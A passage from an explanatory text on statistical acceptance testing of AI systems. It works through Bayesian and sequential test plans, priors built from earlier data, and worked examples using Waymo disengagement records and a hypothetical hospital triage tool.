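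Real incident rates are not limited to two values, so the calculation has to cover all of them. Let π(λ) be the prior density of the incident rate and P(accept | λ) the chance that a system with rate λ passes, which is the Poisson sum for 0 to c incidents. The acceptance probability is the average of that chance over the prior:

P(accept) = ∫ (0 to ∞) P(accept | λ) · π(λ) dλ

The posterior consumer's risk is the part of this total that comes from unacceptable rates:

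∫ (λ1 to ∞) P(accept | λ) · π(λ) dλ / P(accept)

The posterior producer's risk is the corresponding share of the failures:

∫ (0 to λ0) [1 − P(accept | λ)] · π(λ) dλ / [1 − P(accept)]

(These are the formulas that Zheng and colleagues use. One sentence in their paper describes the acceptance probability as conditional on a successful test, which would make it 1, but their formula is correct.)

The average and posterior consumer's risks have the same numerator, the probability that a system has an unacceptable failure rate and still passes. The average risk divides this by the prior probability of an unacceptable rate, ∫ (λ1 to ∞) π(λ) dλ, which gives the probability that a system with an unacceptable rate passes. The posterior risk divides it by the probability of passing, which gives the probability that a system that passed has an unacceptable rate.

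The integrals usually have no simple solution, so analysts estimate them by simulation. They draw many rates at random from the prior, calculate the chance of passing for each one, and add up the results. They don't need to simulate incidents, because the Poisson formula gives the chance of passing directly.

Five draws are far too few for real use but enough to show the method. Suppose the drawn rates are one incident in 80,000 cases, one in 40,000, one in 20,000, one in 10,000 and one in 5,000. Under the 30-day plan, the chances of passing are 0.688, 0.473, 0.224, 0.050 and 0.0025 respectively, which add up to 1.437.

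- Dividing the total by five gives an acceptance probability of 29%.
- The two unacceptable rates contribute 0.0525 of the 1.437, so the posterior consumer's risk is 3.7%.
- The chances of failing add up to 3.563, of which the two good rates contribute 0.839, so the posterior producer's risk is 24%.

The draw at one in 20,000 lies between the two thresholds. It accounts for 16% of the passes, but accepting it is not an error under either risk. So even when the posterior consumer's risk is low, many of the remaining accepted systems may be mediocre.

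### Assurance tests for Waymo's cars

Zheng and colleagues applied this method to self-driving cars, counting disengagements as incidents. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report every disengagement, and since December 2017 the reports have included exact dates. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) cleaned the records from December 2017 to November 2019 for *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*. Waymo drove the farthest in those two years. Its 123 cars covered 2.71 million miles, and it reported 224 disengagements, or 0.083 per 1,000 miles.

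Zheng and colleagues began with a nearly flat prior, which favours no particular rate, and updated it with Waymo's two years of data. They used the resulting distribution as the prior for planning a new test. They represented it with 1,001 draws and calculated the risks as described above.

In the first version of the study, the disengagement rate no longer changes, so only the total number of vehicle-days matters. Ten cars driving for 100 days are equivalent to five driving for 200. Each car covers 210 miles a day. The unacceptable rate is 0.016 disengagements per vehicle-day, or one in about 13,100 miles, and the good rate is 0.013, or one in about 16,200 miles. The researchers tried test lengths from 200 to 3,650 vehicle-days and limits from 0 to 50 disengagements.

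Zheng and colleagues used a *Pareto front* to choose among the many plans. They required a posterior consumer's risk of at most 0.086 and compared the remaining plans on posterior producer's risk, acceptance probability and length. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and the front consists of the plans that no other plan dominates.

Fifty-one plans survived, one for each limit from 0 to 50 disengagements. For a given limit, a longer test lowers the posterior consumer's risk but worsens the other three criteria, so the shortest test that meets the requirement is best on all three. Choosing between limits involves a trade-off, because allowing more disengagements requires a longer test but rejects fewer good fleets.

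Three of the 51 plans appear below. The last two columns are classical risks, calculated here from the plans with the Poisson formula.

| Vehicle-days | Disengagements allowed | Posterior consumer's risk | Posterior producer's risk | Acceptance probability | Fleet at exactly the unacceptable rate passes | Fleet at exactly the good rate fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 687 | 10 | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.637 | 46% | 29% |
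| 965 | 15 | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.710 | 52% | 20% |
| 1,302 | 21 | 0.086 | 0.099 | 0.763 | 57% | 13% |

Zheng and colleagues let users choose a plan based on their priorities. A company that can tolerate at most ten disengagements would take the first plan, and one with a budget of 1,000 vehicle-days would take the second. A company that wants a posterior producer's risk below 0.1 needs the third. The third plan nearly doubles the length of the test compared with the first and nearly halves the posterior producer's risk.

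The posterior consumer's risk of 0.086 is low mainly because the prior already made an unacceptable rate improbable. The classical consumer's risk, which is the chance that a fleet exactly at the unacceptable rate passes, is about one in two for each of these plans, compared with about one in three for the military plans with the highest risks.

Judging by the study's results, the chance of an unacceptable rate was about 15% before any testing. The posterior consumer's risk never rose above about 0.15 in any of the study's plans, some of which allow 50 disengagements in 200 vehicle-days. Even a fleet at the unacceptable rate would average only about three in that time, so practically every fleet passes, and passing leaves the risk at its prior value. Passing a test of 1,302 vehicle-days reduces it to 8.6%. By the same reasoning, the highest posterior producer's risk, 0.35, is roughly the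 prior chance of a good rate. About half of the prior lies between the thresholds, where the study counts neither verdict as a mistake.

### A plan for a changing rate

In the second version, the disengagement rate changes as the developer improves the software. Zheng and colleagues describe the change with a Weibull growth curve fitted to the same Waymo data. They judge the fleet on its average rate over the next two years. For a fleet of five cars, each driving 200 miles a day, they set the unacceptable average at 0.0132 disengagements per vehicle-day and the good average at 0.009. They relax the limit on the posterior consumer's risk to 0.13 because they expect the risk to be higher when the rate varies.

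One of the resulting plans tests the five cars for 157 days each and allows 11 disengagements. Its posterior consumer's risk is 0.126, its posterior producer's risk is 0.144 and its acceptance probability is 0.703. Extending the test to 252 days and allowing 19 disengagements cuts the posterior producer's risk to 0.060 and raises the acceptance probability to 0.810.

A pass under the 157-day plan is partly a forecast, because more than three-quarters of the two years it is supposed to cover come after the test. Disengagements in that period have to be predicted from the growth curve, and the Weibull curve is optimistic. At a steady mileage, the total number it predicts levels off at a fixed ceiling, however many years the car keeps driving. This may suit a program with a limited number of bugs for engineers to remove, but it is less plausible for a car that keeps meeting new streets, roadworks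 and drivers.

### How far the results hold

Even the constant-rate plans depend on this curve. Over the two years, Waymo's cars averaged 0.0174 disengagements per vehicle-day at the study's mileage, which is worse than the unacceptable rate of 0.016. The prior looks favourable because Zheng and colleagues assume that the rate fell during those years and then stayed constant. Hong and colleagues did find such a fall. Their best simple curve for Waymo drops from about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles to about 0.05, which would be 0.0105 per vehicle-day and well within the acceptable range.

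Pan and colleagues later reanalysed the data by month and were less sure. They estimated a decline of about 2% a month, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson model allows. After accounting for this extra variation, they could not distinguish the decline from no change, and they advised continuing to monitor rather than claiming progress.

This disagreement greatly affects the verdict. If the rate was constant throughout, Waymo's 224 disengagements imply about an 88% chance that it was above 0.016, instead of 15%. A fleet that passed the 1,302-day plan would then still have a roughly 80% chance of being unacceptable, instead of 8.6%. (The 88% and 80% are rough calculations from the published totals.) Only the assumption about improvement differs between the two cases, and a regulator who saw just the 8.6% would not know that it depended on that assumption.

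The verdict is this sensitive partly because the two thresholds are so close. The unacceptable rate is only 1.23 times the good rate, while practical military plans normally use a ratio of at least 1.5. With these thresholds, a company would need about 17,400 vehicle-days to hold both classical risks at 5%. That is 13 times the longest plan in the table and would take ten cars nearly five years. A test of 1,302 vehicle-days can't separate such similar rates, so the verdict depends mostly on the prior.

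Disengagements are also only a proxy for harm. They occur when the system gives a warning or the test driver decides to take over. Hong and colleagues explain that researchers use them because it can be hard to tell who was responsible for a collision. But a cautious driver produces more disengagements than a relaxed one in the same car. Pan and colleagues add that the count misses dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over, and warn against pooling disengagements with the much rarer collisions unless the analysis models their severity. The equivalent for the triage tool would be how often nurses overrule it. Overrides would accumulate quickly, but they would also become less frequent if the nurses stopped checking the tool's output.

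The data are now nearly seven years old. Zheng and colleagues hoped to obtain more from California. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a public repository that makes the cleaned records easier to use, but the Waymo records that Pan and colleagues took from it in 2026 still end in November 2019. These records are useful for demonstrating the method, but they are weak evidence about any car on the road today. The formulas don't determine how much weight an old record deserves, so whoever chooses the prior has to decide that separately.

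Zheng and colleagues designed their plans for road tests with a human ready to take control, so using them to monitor a deployed system extends them beyond their original purpose. The formulas work for any count and any exposure, but a limit that is acceptable in a road test may not be acceptable after deployment. Each disengagement in a road test is an occasion when the driver took the wheel, usually without harm to anyone. A limit of 21 may be reasonable for the cars, but a hospital that applied the same limit to harmful incidents would not reject its tool until a 22nd patient had been harmed.

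## How much earlier data should count

Suppose the developer ran the triage tool on 20,000 cases before release and recorded no incidents. A zero-incident plan requires 29,957 cases without an incident, so the developer might argue that two-thirds of them are already done. The hospital might reply that the earlier cases shouldn't count because they came from a test and not from its own emergency department. Bayesian methods let the parties give those cases any weight from zero to full, but someone still has to choose the weight.

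### The gamma prior

Analysts usually describe an unknown incident rate with a *gamma distribution*, because new data are easy to add to it. Its density is proportional to

λ^(a − 1) · exp(−bλ)

and its mean is a/b. Roughly speaking, a acts as a number of incidents and b as an exposure. If the tool then has k incidents in T cases, the Poisson probability of that result is proportional to λ^k · exp(−λT). Multiplying the two expressions gives another gamma distribution, with parameters a + k and b + T. To update the prior, the analyst therefore adds the incidents to a and the exposure to b.

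The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society, gives an example with light bulbs. Engineers expect 0.025 failures an hour, with a standard error of 0.01. This corresponds to a = 6 and b = 250 hours, so their experience counts for as much as 250 hours of testing. A trial then has 5 failures in 500 hours. Adding these results gives a = 11 and b = 750 hours, so the new estimate is 11/750, or about 0.015 failures an hour, compared with 0.010 from the trial alone.

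An analyst with no earlier evidence often starts from a flat prior, with a = 1 and b = 0, which treats all rates as equally probable. SaRS uses this prior to show how hard it is to express ignorance about a failure rate. Because a rate has no upper limit, the probabilities in a flat prior can't add up to 1. The prior is also pessimistic about the tool rather than neutral, because it gives rates between one and two per 10,000 as much weight as all rates below one per 10,000, and gives that same weight to every higher interval of equal width.

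Suppose the hospital starts from the flat prior and requires a 95% posterior probability that the rate is below one in 10,000. After k incidents in a total exposure B, the probability that the rate is above λ1 is the same Poisson sum that gave the consumer's risk, with k in place of c and B in place of T. The required totals are therefore the ones in the earlier table of monitoring plans, such as 29,957 cases with no incidents and 77,537 with three. Subtracting the earlier cases gives the number of further days without an incident:

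| Incidents in the 20,000 earlier cases | Earlier cases at full weight | At half weight | At zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 1 | 27 days | 29 days | 30 days |
| 2 | 43 days | 37 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 58 days | 45 days | 30 days |

A pre-release record with no incidents saves the developer up to 20 days of monitoring. A single incident cancels almost all of that saving, and with two or more the hospital has to monitor for longer than it would have without the tests.

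### When earlier cases deserve full weight

Pre-release cases deserve full weight if each was as likely to produce a recorded incident as a case in the hospital will be. This can fail in several ways:

- **Users.** In the test, the developer's own staff may have read the tool's rankings carefully. In the hospital, a tired nurse on a night shift may follow a wrong ranking that a tester would have questioned.
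- **Tasks.** The test cases may have come from daytime arrivals at one hospital, or left out children or patients who speak another language.
- **System version.** The developer may have changed the model after the test. SaRS warns that wishful thinking is especially likely when equipment enters a trial with several untested modifications.
- **Incident detection.** A test on old patient records harms nobody, so reviewers have to judge which wrong rankings would have caused harm. They may miss some that a real patient's deterioration would reveal.

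If the earlier reviewers missed some incidents, the number of earlier cases should be multiplied by the fraction of incidents they caught. Suppose they noticed only half. Then 20,000 cases with no recorded incident are worth as much as 10,000 fully checked ones, because the chance of an empty record is exp(−10,000λ) either way. If the reviewers recorded three incidents, all three still count in full while the exposure is halved, so the hospital needs 68 clean days instead of 58.

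Such a number is rarely available for the other differences. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, guidance from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, tells analysts to weight earlier data by their relevance to the current test, but gives no formula. It also suggests using earlier data to decide what the new test should focus on. If the developer has already tested the model thoroughly, the hospital can learn more by watching how nurses work with it than by repeating the developer's tests.

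### Power priors and mixture priors

A *power prior* discounts all of the earlier data equally by raising the data's likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1. If the developer had k0 incidents in n0 cases, the gamma parameters become a + w·k0 and b + w·n0. The half-weight column of the table above uses a power prior with w = 0.5.

Discounting earlier data is less cautious when the record is bad, because it shortens the monitoring period. After three earlier incidents, halving the weight w cuts the period from 58 days to 45. Developers would therefore argue that the earlier tests were irrelevant if their record was poor and realistic if it was good. The parties should agree on w before either knows the results.

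A power prior also does not correct bias in the earlier data. At half weight, 60,000 clean pre-release cases count as 30,000, and the tool needs no monitoring, even if the test left out a whole group of patients. The hospital can prevent this by limiting how many earlier cases may count. A limit of 15,000, for example, guarantees at least 15 days of new data. This fits DOT&E's advice to avoid priors so informative that the new test can add almost no information.

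With a *mixture prior*, the weight given to the earlier data depends on the new data. The analyst combines two distributions, one for the case where the earlier data apply and one for the case where they don't, and gives each a starting probability. Bayes' theorem then shifts probability towards the distribution that better predicts the monitoring results.

Suppose the hospital gives even odds to two descriptions of the triage tool. One includes the 20,000 clean cases in full (a = 1, b = 20,000). The other leaves them out and describes a poor tool, with an average rate of one in 5,000 (a = 1, b = 5,000). After ten clean days, the probability that the earlier data apply rises from 50% to 67%, and after 17 clean days the hospital reaches its 95% requirement. If the tool instead has three incidents in the first ten days, the probability that the earlier data apply falls to 20%. With a power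 prior, the weight given to the earlier data would have stayed the same.

The mixture still depends on its starting odds and on how pessimistic the second description is. A flat prior can't be the second description because its probabilities don't add up to 1, so it gives no definite prediction to compare with the first description's.

### Separate priors for planning and judging

Zheng and colleagues' test plans for self-driving cars used a single prior both to choose the length of the test and to calculate the risks of a wrong verdict. Wilson and Farrow recommend using a separate prior for each task. The producer uses a *design prior*, which expresses its own beliefs, to plan the size of the test. An *analysis prior*, which can be the consumer's own or a deliberately sceptical one, is used to judge whether the product passes. The parties can also judge the result with a classical test,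 which needs no prior.

In the triage example, a developer with 20,000 clean pre-release cases could use them to update the flat prior and take the result as its design prior, while the regulator keeps to plans with a 5% consumer's risk. The developer would have a 40% chance of passing the 30-day plan and a 65% chance of passing the 105-day plan, which allows five incidents. With 200,000 clean cases, it would have an 87% chance of passing the 30-day plan and a 96% chance of passing the 47-day plan, which allows one incident. A developer with the longer record can choose a shorter trial with more confidence, but a tool at the unacceptable rate still has a 5% chance of passing whichever plan the developer picks.

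Wilson and Farrow tried this separation on emergency diesel generators for nuclear plants, which had to start successfully at least 96% of the time. Their design prior gave a new generator an 80% chance of meeting the target. They compared three ways of judging the test. One was an exact classical test. Another was a *sceptical prior*, which gave the generator only a 5% chance of meeting the target. The last was a mixture with 60% weight on a favourable distribution and 40% on an unfavourable one. They then looked for the number of trial starts that would give the producer an even chance of passing:

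| How the test is judged | Starts needed, no earlier data | Starts needed, earlier data in the design prior only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact classical test | 227 | 74 |
| Sceptical prior | 279 | 141 |
| Mixture prior | 222 | 78 |

The earlier data came from 63 similar generators at US nuclear plants. Most of these generators had failed in fewer than 3% of their starts. The standard for passing stayed the same. In the classical case, the smallest test that can demonstrate 96% reliability at 95% confidence is 74 starts without a failure. Before seeing the earlier data, a producer would have thought such a strict test too risky. Without those data, even 100,000 starts would give the producer only a 79.4% chance of passing, because under the design prior the generator has an 80% chance of meeting the target.

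This separation addresses much of the regulator's worry about optimistic developers, because a developer who is too optimistic chooses an unsuitable trial and is likely to fail it. However, sound earlier evidence doesn't make the tool any easier to approve, so patients may wait longer than necessary for a good tool.

### When developer and regulator disagree

Lindley and Singpurwalla (1991), in *On the evidence needed to reach agreed action between adversaries*, consider a manufacturer and a consumer who hold different beliefs about a quantity, such as a failure rate. The consumer has two possible decisions, and the manufacturer offers to carry out an agreed kind of experiment in the hope of changing the consumer's mind. Lindley and Singpurwalla work out how much experimenting is worthwhile, including when the data are Poisson counts.

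For the triage tool, suppose the developer and the regulator agree that the incident rate is either the good one or the unacceptable one. The developer is 90% sure that it is good, and the regulator will accept the tool only when 95% sure. As calculated earlier, a regulator who starts out 90% sure needs 10 clean days, one who starts at 50% needs 39, and one who starts at 10% needs 69. The developer estimates its chances of getting that many clean days at 74%, 34% and 16%. If the trial is expensive, the developer may do better to improve the tool or withdraw it than to try to convince the most sceptical regulator.

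The developer can make this calculation only if it knows what will satisfy the regulator, a condition Lindley and Singpurwalla (1993) set for their method in *Adversarial Life Testing*. *Bayesian reliability acceptance sampling plan with optional warranty under hybrid censoring* (Das and Pradhan, 2024) adds a step before the test. If the consumer rejects the product, the manufacturer offers a warranty, and runs a life test only if the consumer still refuses.

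More testing can hurt the developer when the regulator's rule is fixed. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, prove that more informative data never increase the experimenter's expected loss if the decision maker uses the experimenter's beliefs and aims, but that they can under other rules. For example, under the rule "accept only if there are no incidents", a tool at the good rate passes 47% of the time after 30 days but only 7% of the time after 105 days. The longer trial gives far more information about the tool, but the rule rejects the tool after a single incident regardless of the trial's length. A regulator who asks for a longer period should therefore also allow more incidents.

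### Conservative Bayesian inference

All the priors so far require a complete distribution, which an assessor can seldom justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the few probabilities that the assessor can defend. It then uses the prior consistent with them that is least favourable to the claim.

Suppose the developer's documentation and tests justify an 80% probability that the triage tool's incident rate is one in 40,000 or lower. The assessor has no basis for dividing the remaining 20% among higher rates. The hospital wants a 95% probability that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

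1. The assessor places the 80% where a clean record supports it least. Within the permitted range that is exactly one in 40,000, since a tool with a lower rate would be more likely to have a clean record.
2. The 20% has to go somewhere above one in 40,000. At one in 20,000 it would still count in favour of the claim, and at one in 1,000 a few clean days would rule it out. The worst place is just above one in 10,000, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be.
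3. After T clean cases, Bayes' theorem gives the claim a probability of

0.8 · exp(−T/40,000) / [0.8 · exp(−T/40,000) + 0.2 · exp(−T/10,000)]

This is 89% after ten days and reaches 95% after 21. Every other prior with the same 80% gives the claim at least as much support.

An ordinary gamma prior can satisfy the same 80% statement and lead to a very different conclusion. With a = 1, a prior with 80% of its probability below one in 40,000 has only 0.16% above one in 10,000. The hospital would be 99.8% sure of the claim before the first patient arrived. Most of that certainty comes from the shape of the curve, which the analyst chose for convenience. SaRS describes the same problem in reliability testing, where both a weak prior and a strong one can satisfy a single statement such as "90% sure that the reliability exceeds 60%".

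The worst-case prior has only two possible rates, so the calculation is the same as for the invented market of good and unacceptable tools. The results of 10, 39 and 69 days therefore hold for any spread of incident rates, as long as at least 90%, 50% or 10% of tools, respectively, have the good rate or a lower one.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that nobody has to believe the worst-case prior. It is only a cautious interpretation of the assessor's beliefs, which are stated as constraints. As the assessor justifies more of the distribution, the answer approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference. If the triage assessor could also show that half of the doubtful 20% of probability lies below a failure rate of one in 10,000, the monitoring period would fall from 21 days to 11. Evidence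 that rules out very bad tools can therefore be as useful as further evidence that the tool is excellent.

The method is conservative only about the claim for which the assessor chose the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question, because any error will then be optimistic. After the 21 clean days, the prior above predicts 10.5 incidents in the following year, while the worst case for that prediction is 10.6. The difference is small here but could be larger in other cases.

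### Fatality-free miles for self-driving cars

Zhao and colleagues developed their version for self-driving cars. They published the main results in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) and extended them a year later. They consider the claim that a car causes no more fatalities per mile than human drivers in the United States did in 2013, when the rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The classical calculation in Kalra and Paddock's RAND study requires 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence in that claim, whereas Zhao and colleagues require only 69 million.

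The smaller number depends on a strong belief. Before any road testing, the assessor must be 90% sure that the car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. The only other assumption is that no car can have a fatality rate below one in 10^15 miles, because tyres and engines will sometimes fail. With k = 0, the general formula reduces to

n = ln[19 · (1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

where θ is the prior confidence, ε is the rate the developers aimed for and p is the rate in the claim. The 19 comes from the odds of 95% to 5%.

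If θ, the assessor's probability that the developers met their goal, is 10% instead of 90%, the same formula requires 476 million miles, well above the classical figure. The two methods agree when θ is about 49%. If θ is lower than that, the assessor must ask for more miles than the classical method requires.

The conservative method can also require more miles than the classical one when the prior is strong. The required mileage grows without limit as the claim p approaches the goal ε. Even at 90% confidence, the conservative method needs more miles for any claim less than about a third above the goal. For a claim stricter than the goal, no amount of driving is enough, because the assessor never justified any belief about rates that low. After fatalities, the conservative method can also require many times as many miles as the classical one.

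The method is more practical for less demanding claims. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000. At 90% prior confidence, the formula requires 830 miles without a failure, while the classical method requires 2,996.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that moves to a new city or receives a major update. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs about 19 million fatality-free miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed with no earlier data.

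The old data still reduce the number of new miles needed, although this result seems to argue for discarding them. The authors point out that the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its goal, but has less confidence in the new one. With a 20% doubt about the update, the two beliefs together guarantee only a 70% probability that the new version meets the goal (90% less 20%). By the authors' formula, starting from that probability without the old miles would require about 194 million new ones. The 69 million old miles therefore replace around 20 million new ones, which is less than a third of the old total. At 99% confidence in the update, they replace about 60 million.

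Past a certain point, more failure-free miles from the old version increase the testing required for the new one. In the worst case, a very good record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, which makes the new one more likely to be worse.

### Does a strong prior assume the answer?

The obvious objection is that the 69 million miles provide little of the assurance. They raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 47% chance of completing them without a fatality. The rest of the assurance comes from the belief that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence by driving alone would take 27 billion fatality-free miles.

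Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a belief could come from a separate safety system that stops the car when the main software fails. If that system is simple and involves no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor could then ask what fraction of similarly verified systems proved free of safety faults after long use. This is a reasonable way to support a prior, but few AI systems have a comparable safety system with decades of records. A triage tool that ranks patients has no safe fallback equivalent to stopping the car.

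An overly optimistic prior can lead hospitals to accept more unacceptable tools than they realize. Suppose assessors are 90% sure that each new triage tool is good, but only half are, and the rest fail at the unacceptable rate. Hospitals would monitor for ten days and believe that at most 5% of the tools they accepted were unacceptable, but the true share would be 32%. SaRS says that priors tend to be optimistic, and that a few early successes combined with a strong prior can "demonstrate" a reliability that the equipment doesn't have.

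SaRS, by contrast, calls it "absurd to ignore" what engineers learned during development. Ignoring it can also harm patients. If nine in ten tools really are good, ten days of monitoring are enough, and a good tool has a 78% chance of completing them without an incident, compared with 47% for 30 days. In the earlier example of 20 hospitals waiting for a good tool, the extra 20 days alone lead to about ten incidents that the tool would have prevented.

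The objection is decisive against a prior based on the developer's confidence, but much weaker against one that others can check. SaRS recommends that the parties record the prior before the trial, so that nobody can choose one afterwards to get the result they want. That prevents manipulation but not honest overconfidence, so the regulator should also see how the verdict changes with the prior. For the triage tool, ten days without a failure give a 95% probability that the rate is acceptable if the prior probability of 90% is right, but 68% if it should have been 50%.

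## Deciding while incidents are still coming in

Suppose the triage tool has an incident on day 12 of a 30-day period that allows none. The developer says the tool was unlucky and asks to restart the period. If the tool hasn't changed, the hospital should refuse.

### Restarting or extending a failed period

Each new attempt gives an unacceptable tool another 5% chance of passing. Its chance of passing within five attempts is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, and within fourteen it is 51%. If nobody limits the number of attempts, every tool passes eventually. A tool with the unacceptable failure rate would take an average of 190 days to pass and harm an average of 19 patients in that time. Its certificate would cover only the last 30 days.

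Extending the period is less harmful because the incident stays in the count, but it also raises the consumer's risk. Suppose that after the first incident, the hospital switches to the 47-day plan, which allows one. Each plan has a consumer's risk of 5% when the hospital chooses it in advance, but switching gives an unacceptable tool a second chance to be accepted, which raises the risk to 7.6%. If the hospital keeps switching after further incidents, up to the 105-day plan that allows five, the risk reaches 12.8%.

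Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain the same problem for driver assistance. They start from an example in the automotive standard ISO 21448, in which test cars must cover a set distance without the automatic emergency brake triggering needlessly. If it does, the system fails. The engineers may have to modify it and start a new test, but they must not extend the old one, because that would give a system that is worse than required another chance to pass by luck. The example uses only 67% confidence, so a system exactly at the limit passes a third of the time. It would pass at least one of three attempts 70% of the time.

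A Bayesian rule doesn't avoid this. With a flat prior, as noted earlier, a 95% posterior probability requires the same exposures as the fixed plans. A regulator who checks that probability every day and accepts the tool once it reaches 95% is therefore following the extension rule, which has a 12.8% risk over 105 days. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that Bayesian thresholds don't automatically limit this error when the analyst may stop at any time. The 95% is still a correct statement of belief for someone who holds the prior, but it doesn't limit the consumer's risk to 5%. A regulator who has promised the public that limit needs a different rule.

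### Wald's sequential test

Betschinske and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed test with Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*. The tester calculates how many times more probable the record so far is at the unacceptable rate than at the good rate. For N incidents in T cases, most of the Poisson formula cancels, which leaves

L = (λ1/λ0)^N · exp(−(λ1 − λ0)T)

In the triage example, each incident multiplies L by 4, and each day without an incident reduces it by about 7%. The hospital accepts the tool when L falls to β/(1 − α), rejects it when L rises to (1 − β)/α, and otherwise keeps monitoring. When α and β are both 5%, these limits are 1/19 and 19.

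The limits follow from the definition of L. Any record that leads to acceptance is at least 19 times as probable at the good rate as at the unacceptable one. Adding up the probabilities of all such records shows that an unacceptable tool's chance of passing is at most 1/19 of a good tool's. The same argument in reverse gives the limit for rejection.

Taking logarithms turns both limits into straight lines. The hospital accepts when

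T ≥ [ln((1 − α)/β) + N · ln(λ1/λ0)] / (λ1 − λ0)

and rejects when

T ≤ [N · ln(λ1/λ0) − ln((1 − β)/α)] / (λ1 − λ0)

For the triage tool, acceptance comes after 39 days without an incident, and each incident adds about 18.5 days. Rejection depends on how early the incidents come:

| Incidents so far | Accept on day | Reject if the latest incident came by day | Good tools accepted by the acceptance day |
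|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 37% |
| 1 | 58 | – | 61% |
| 2 | 76 | – | 75% |
| 3 | 95 | 16 | 83% |
| 4 | 113 | 35 | 88% |
| 5 | 132 | 53 | 92% |
| 6 | 150 | 72 | 94% |

Two incidents never suffice for rejection, even if both happen on the first morning. A third incident by day 16 does.

Wald's approximation for the average length of monitoring divides the expected value of ln L at the verdict by its expected change per day. For a good tool this gives about 66 days, compared with 105 under the fixed plan with similar risks. An exact calculation gives 68. The approximation ignores that an incident can push L well past 19, which also lowers the true producer's risk to about 3%, below the planned level. The consumer's risk is 5.1%, slightly higher than planned. A regulator who insists on 5% can accept when L falls to 1/20 instead of 1/19, which adds less than a day.

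The saving is smaller for a bad tool. The sequential test takes about 49 days on average to reach a verdict on a tool at the unacceptable rate. The fixed plan takes about 59 days if the hospital stops at the sixth incident instead of waiting for day 105, and the tool harms about one more patient in those extra 10 days.

Betschinske and colleagues think the main benefit of the sequential test is that monitoring can continue after an incident, not that the minimum monitoring period is shorter. They calculate that, at a consumer's risk of 1%, the sequential test can pass a system sooner than the zero-incident test only if it rejects a good system more than about 92% of the time. However, they compare the record with the test's limits only when an incident occurs, and a hospital that also checks between incidents can accept earlier. Even then, the triage test could accept before day 30 only if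 it rejected a good tool more than 53% of the time, so the developer would fare no better than under the zero-incident plan.

Neither of the two rates being compared may exceed the required failure rate. Betschinske and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal for driver assistance that compared the required rate with a worse one. That test distinguishes barely acceptable systems from clearly bad ones, so a system slightly worse than required can pass far more often than the stated risk. In the triage example, the higher of the two rates can be at most one in 10,000.

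### Why the test needs a maximum duration

Tools whose failure rates fall between the two rates take longest to judge. At about one incident in 18,500 cases, L has no tendency to rise or fall. The average trial then lasts about 97 days, and roughly one in ten is still undecided after 200 days. Wald's test sets no deadline for a verdict, so the parties have to set one.

They also have to agree what happens on that date. If the hospital rejects every undecided tool, the limit can't increase the consumer's risk. With a limit just after day 150, the consumer's risk is 4.9% and the producer's risk rises from about 3% to 6.5%. If the hospital accepts undecided tools instead, the limit helps the developer but increases the risk to patients. If they leave this open until the last day, whoever has more influence could choose the rule after seeing the record.

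A sequential test's maximum length can also exceed the length of a classical test. In *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing*, Roltsch (2025) compares five ways to test software and says that the newer methods shorten tests by 40% to 60%. In his example, the requirement is at least 500 hours between failures and the target is 1,500, with a 20% consumer's risk. The classical test takes 1,497 hours and allows one failure. The sequential test takes between 526 and 1,926 hours, so it can be 65% shorter or 29% longer than the classical test.

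About half of the best-case saving comes from earlier evidence, not from checking the count repeatedly. Roltsch's version starts from an estimate of 500 hours between failures, taken from automated testing during development, which may not apply to the deployed system. Without such an estimate, Wald's formula needs about 1,000 hours without a failure. Roltsch acknowledges that the estimate isn't objective and that a system whose reliability falls between the two requirements may need the maximum time. For a hospital planning its staffing and budget, that maximum can matter as much as the average.

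### Tests that stay valid at any moment

According to *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2026), Wald's test requires the analyst to commit to a stopping condition in advance. Monitoring a deployed tool often doesn't follow such a plan. A newspaper story may prompt an early review, or a new manager may ask for another month of data. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) states that fixed-sample calculations lose their guarantees when people may stop, audit or update a system at any time, as with a classifier that monitors patient risk.

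A small change to the method removes the need for a commitment. The hospital turns the ratio upside down and keeps a running score:

M = (λ0/λ1)^N · exp((λ1 − λ0)T)

The score starts at 1. Each day without an incident raises it by about 8%, and each incident cuts it to a quarter of its value. If the tool has exactly the unacceptable rate, the expected score tomorrow equals the score today, which makes the score a *martingale*. At any worse rate, the expected score falls.

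By *Ville's inequality*, a score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and has no tendency to rise has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were larger, a gambler who collected the score when it first reached 20 would profit on average from a game that offers no average profit. The hospital can therefore check the score every hour and accept the tool once the score reaches 20. The chance of ever accepting an unacceptable tool is at most 5%, however often anyone checks and whatever their reasons for continuing.

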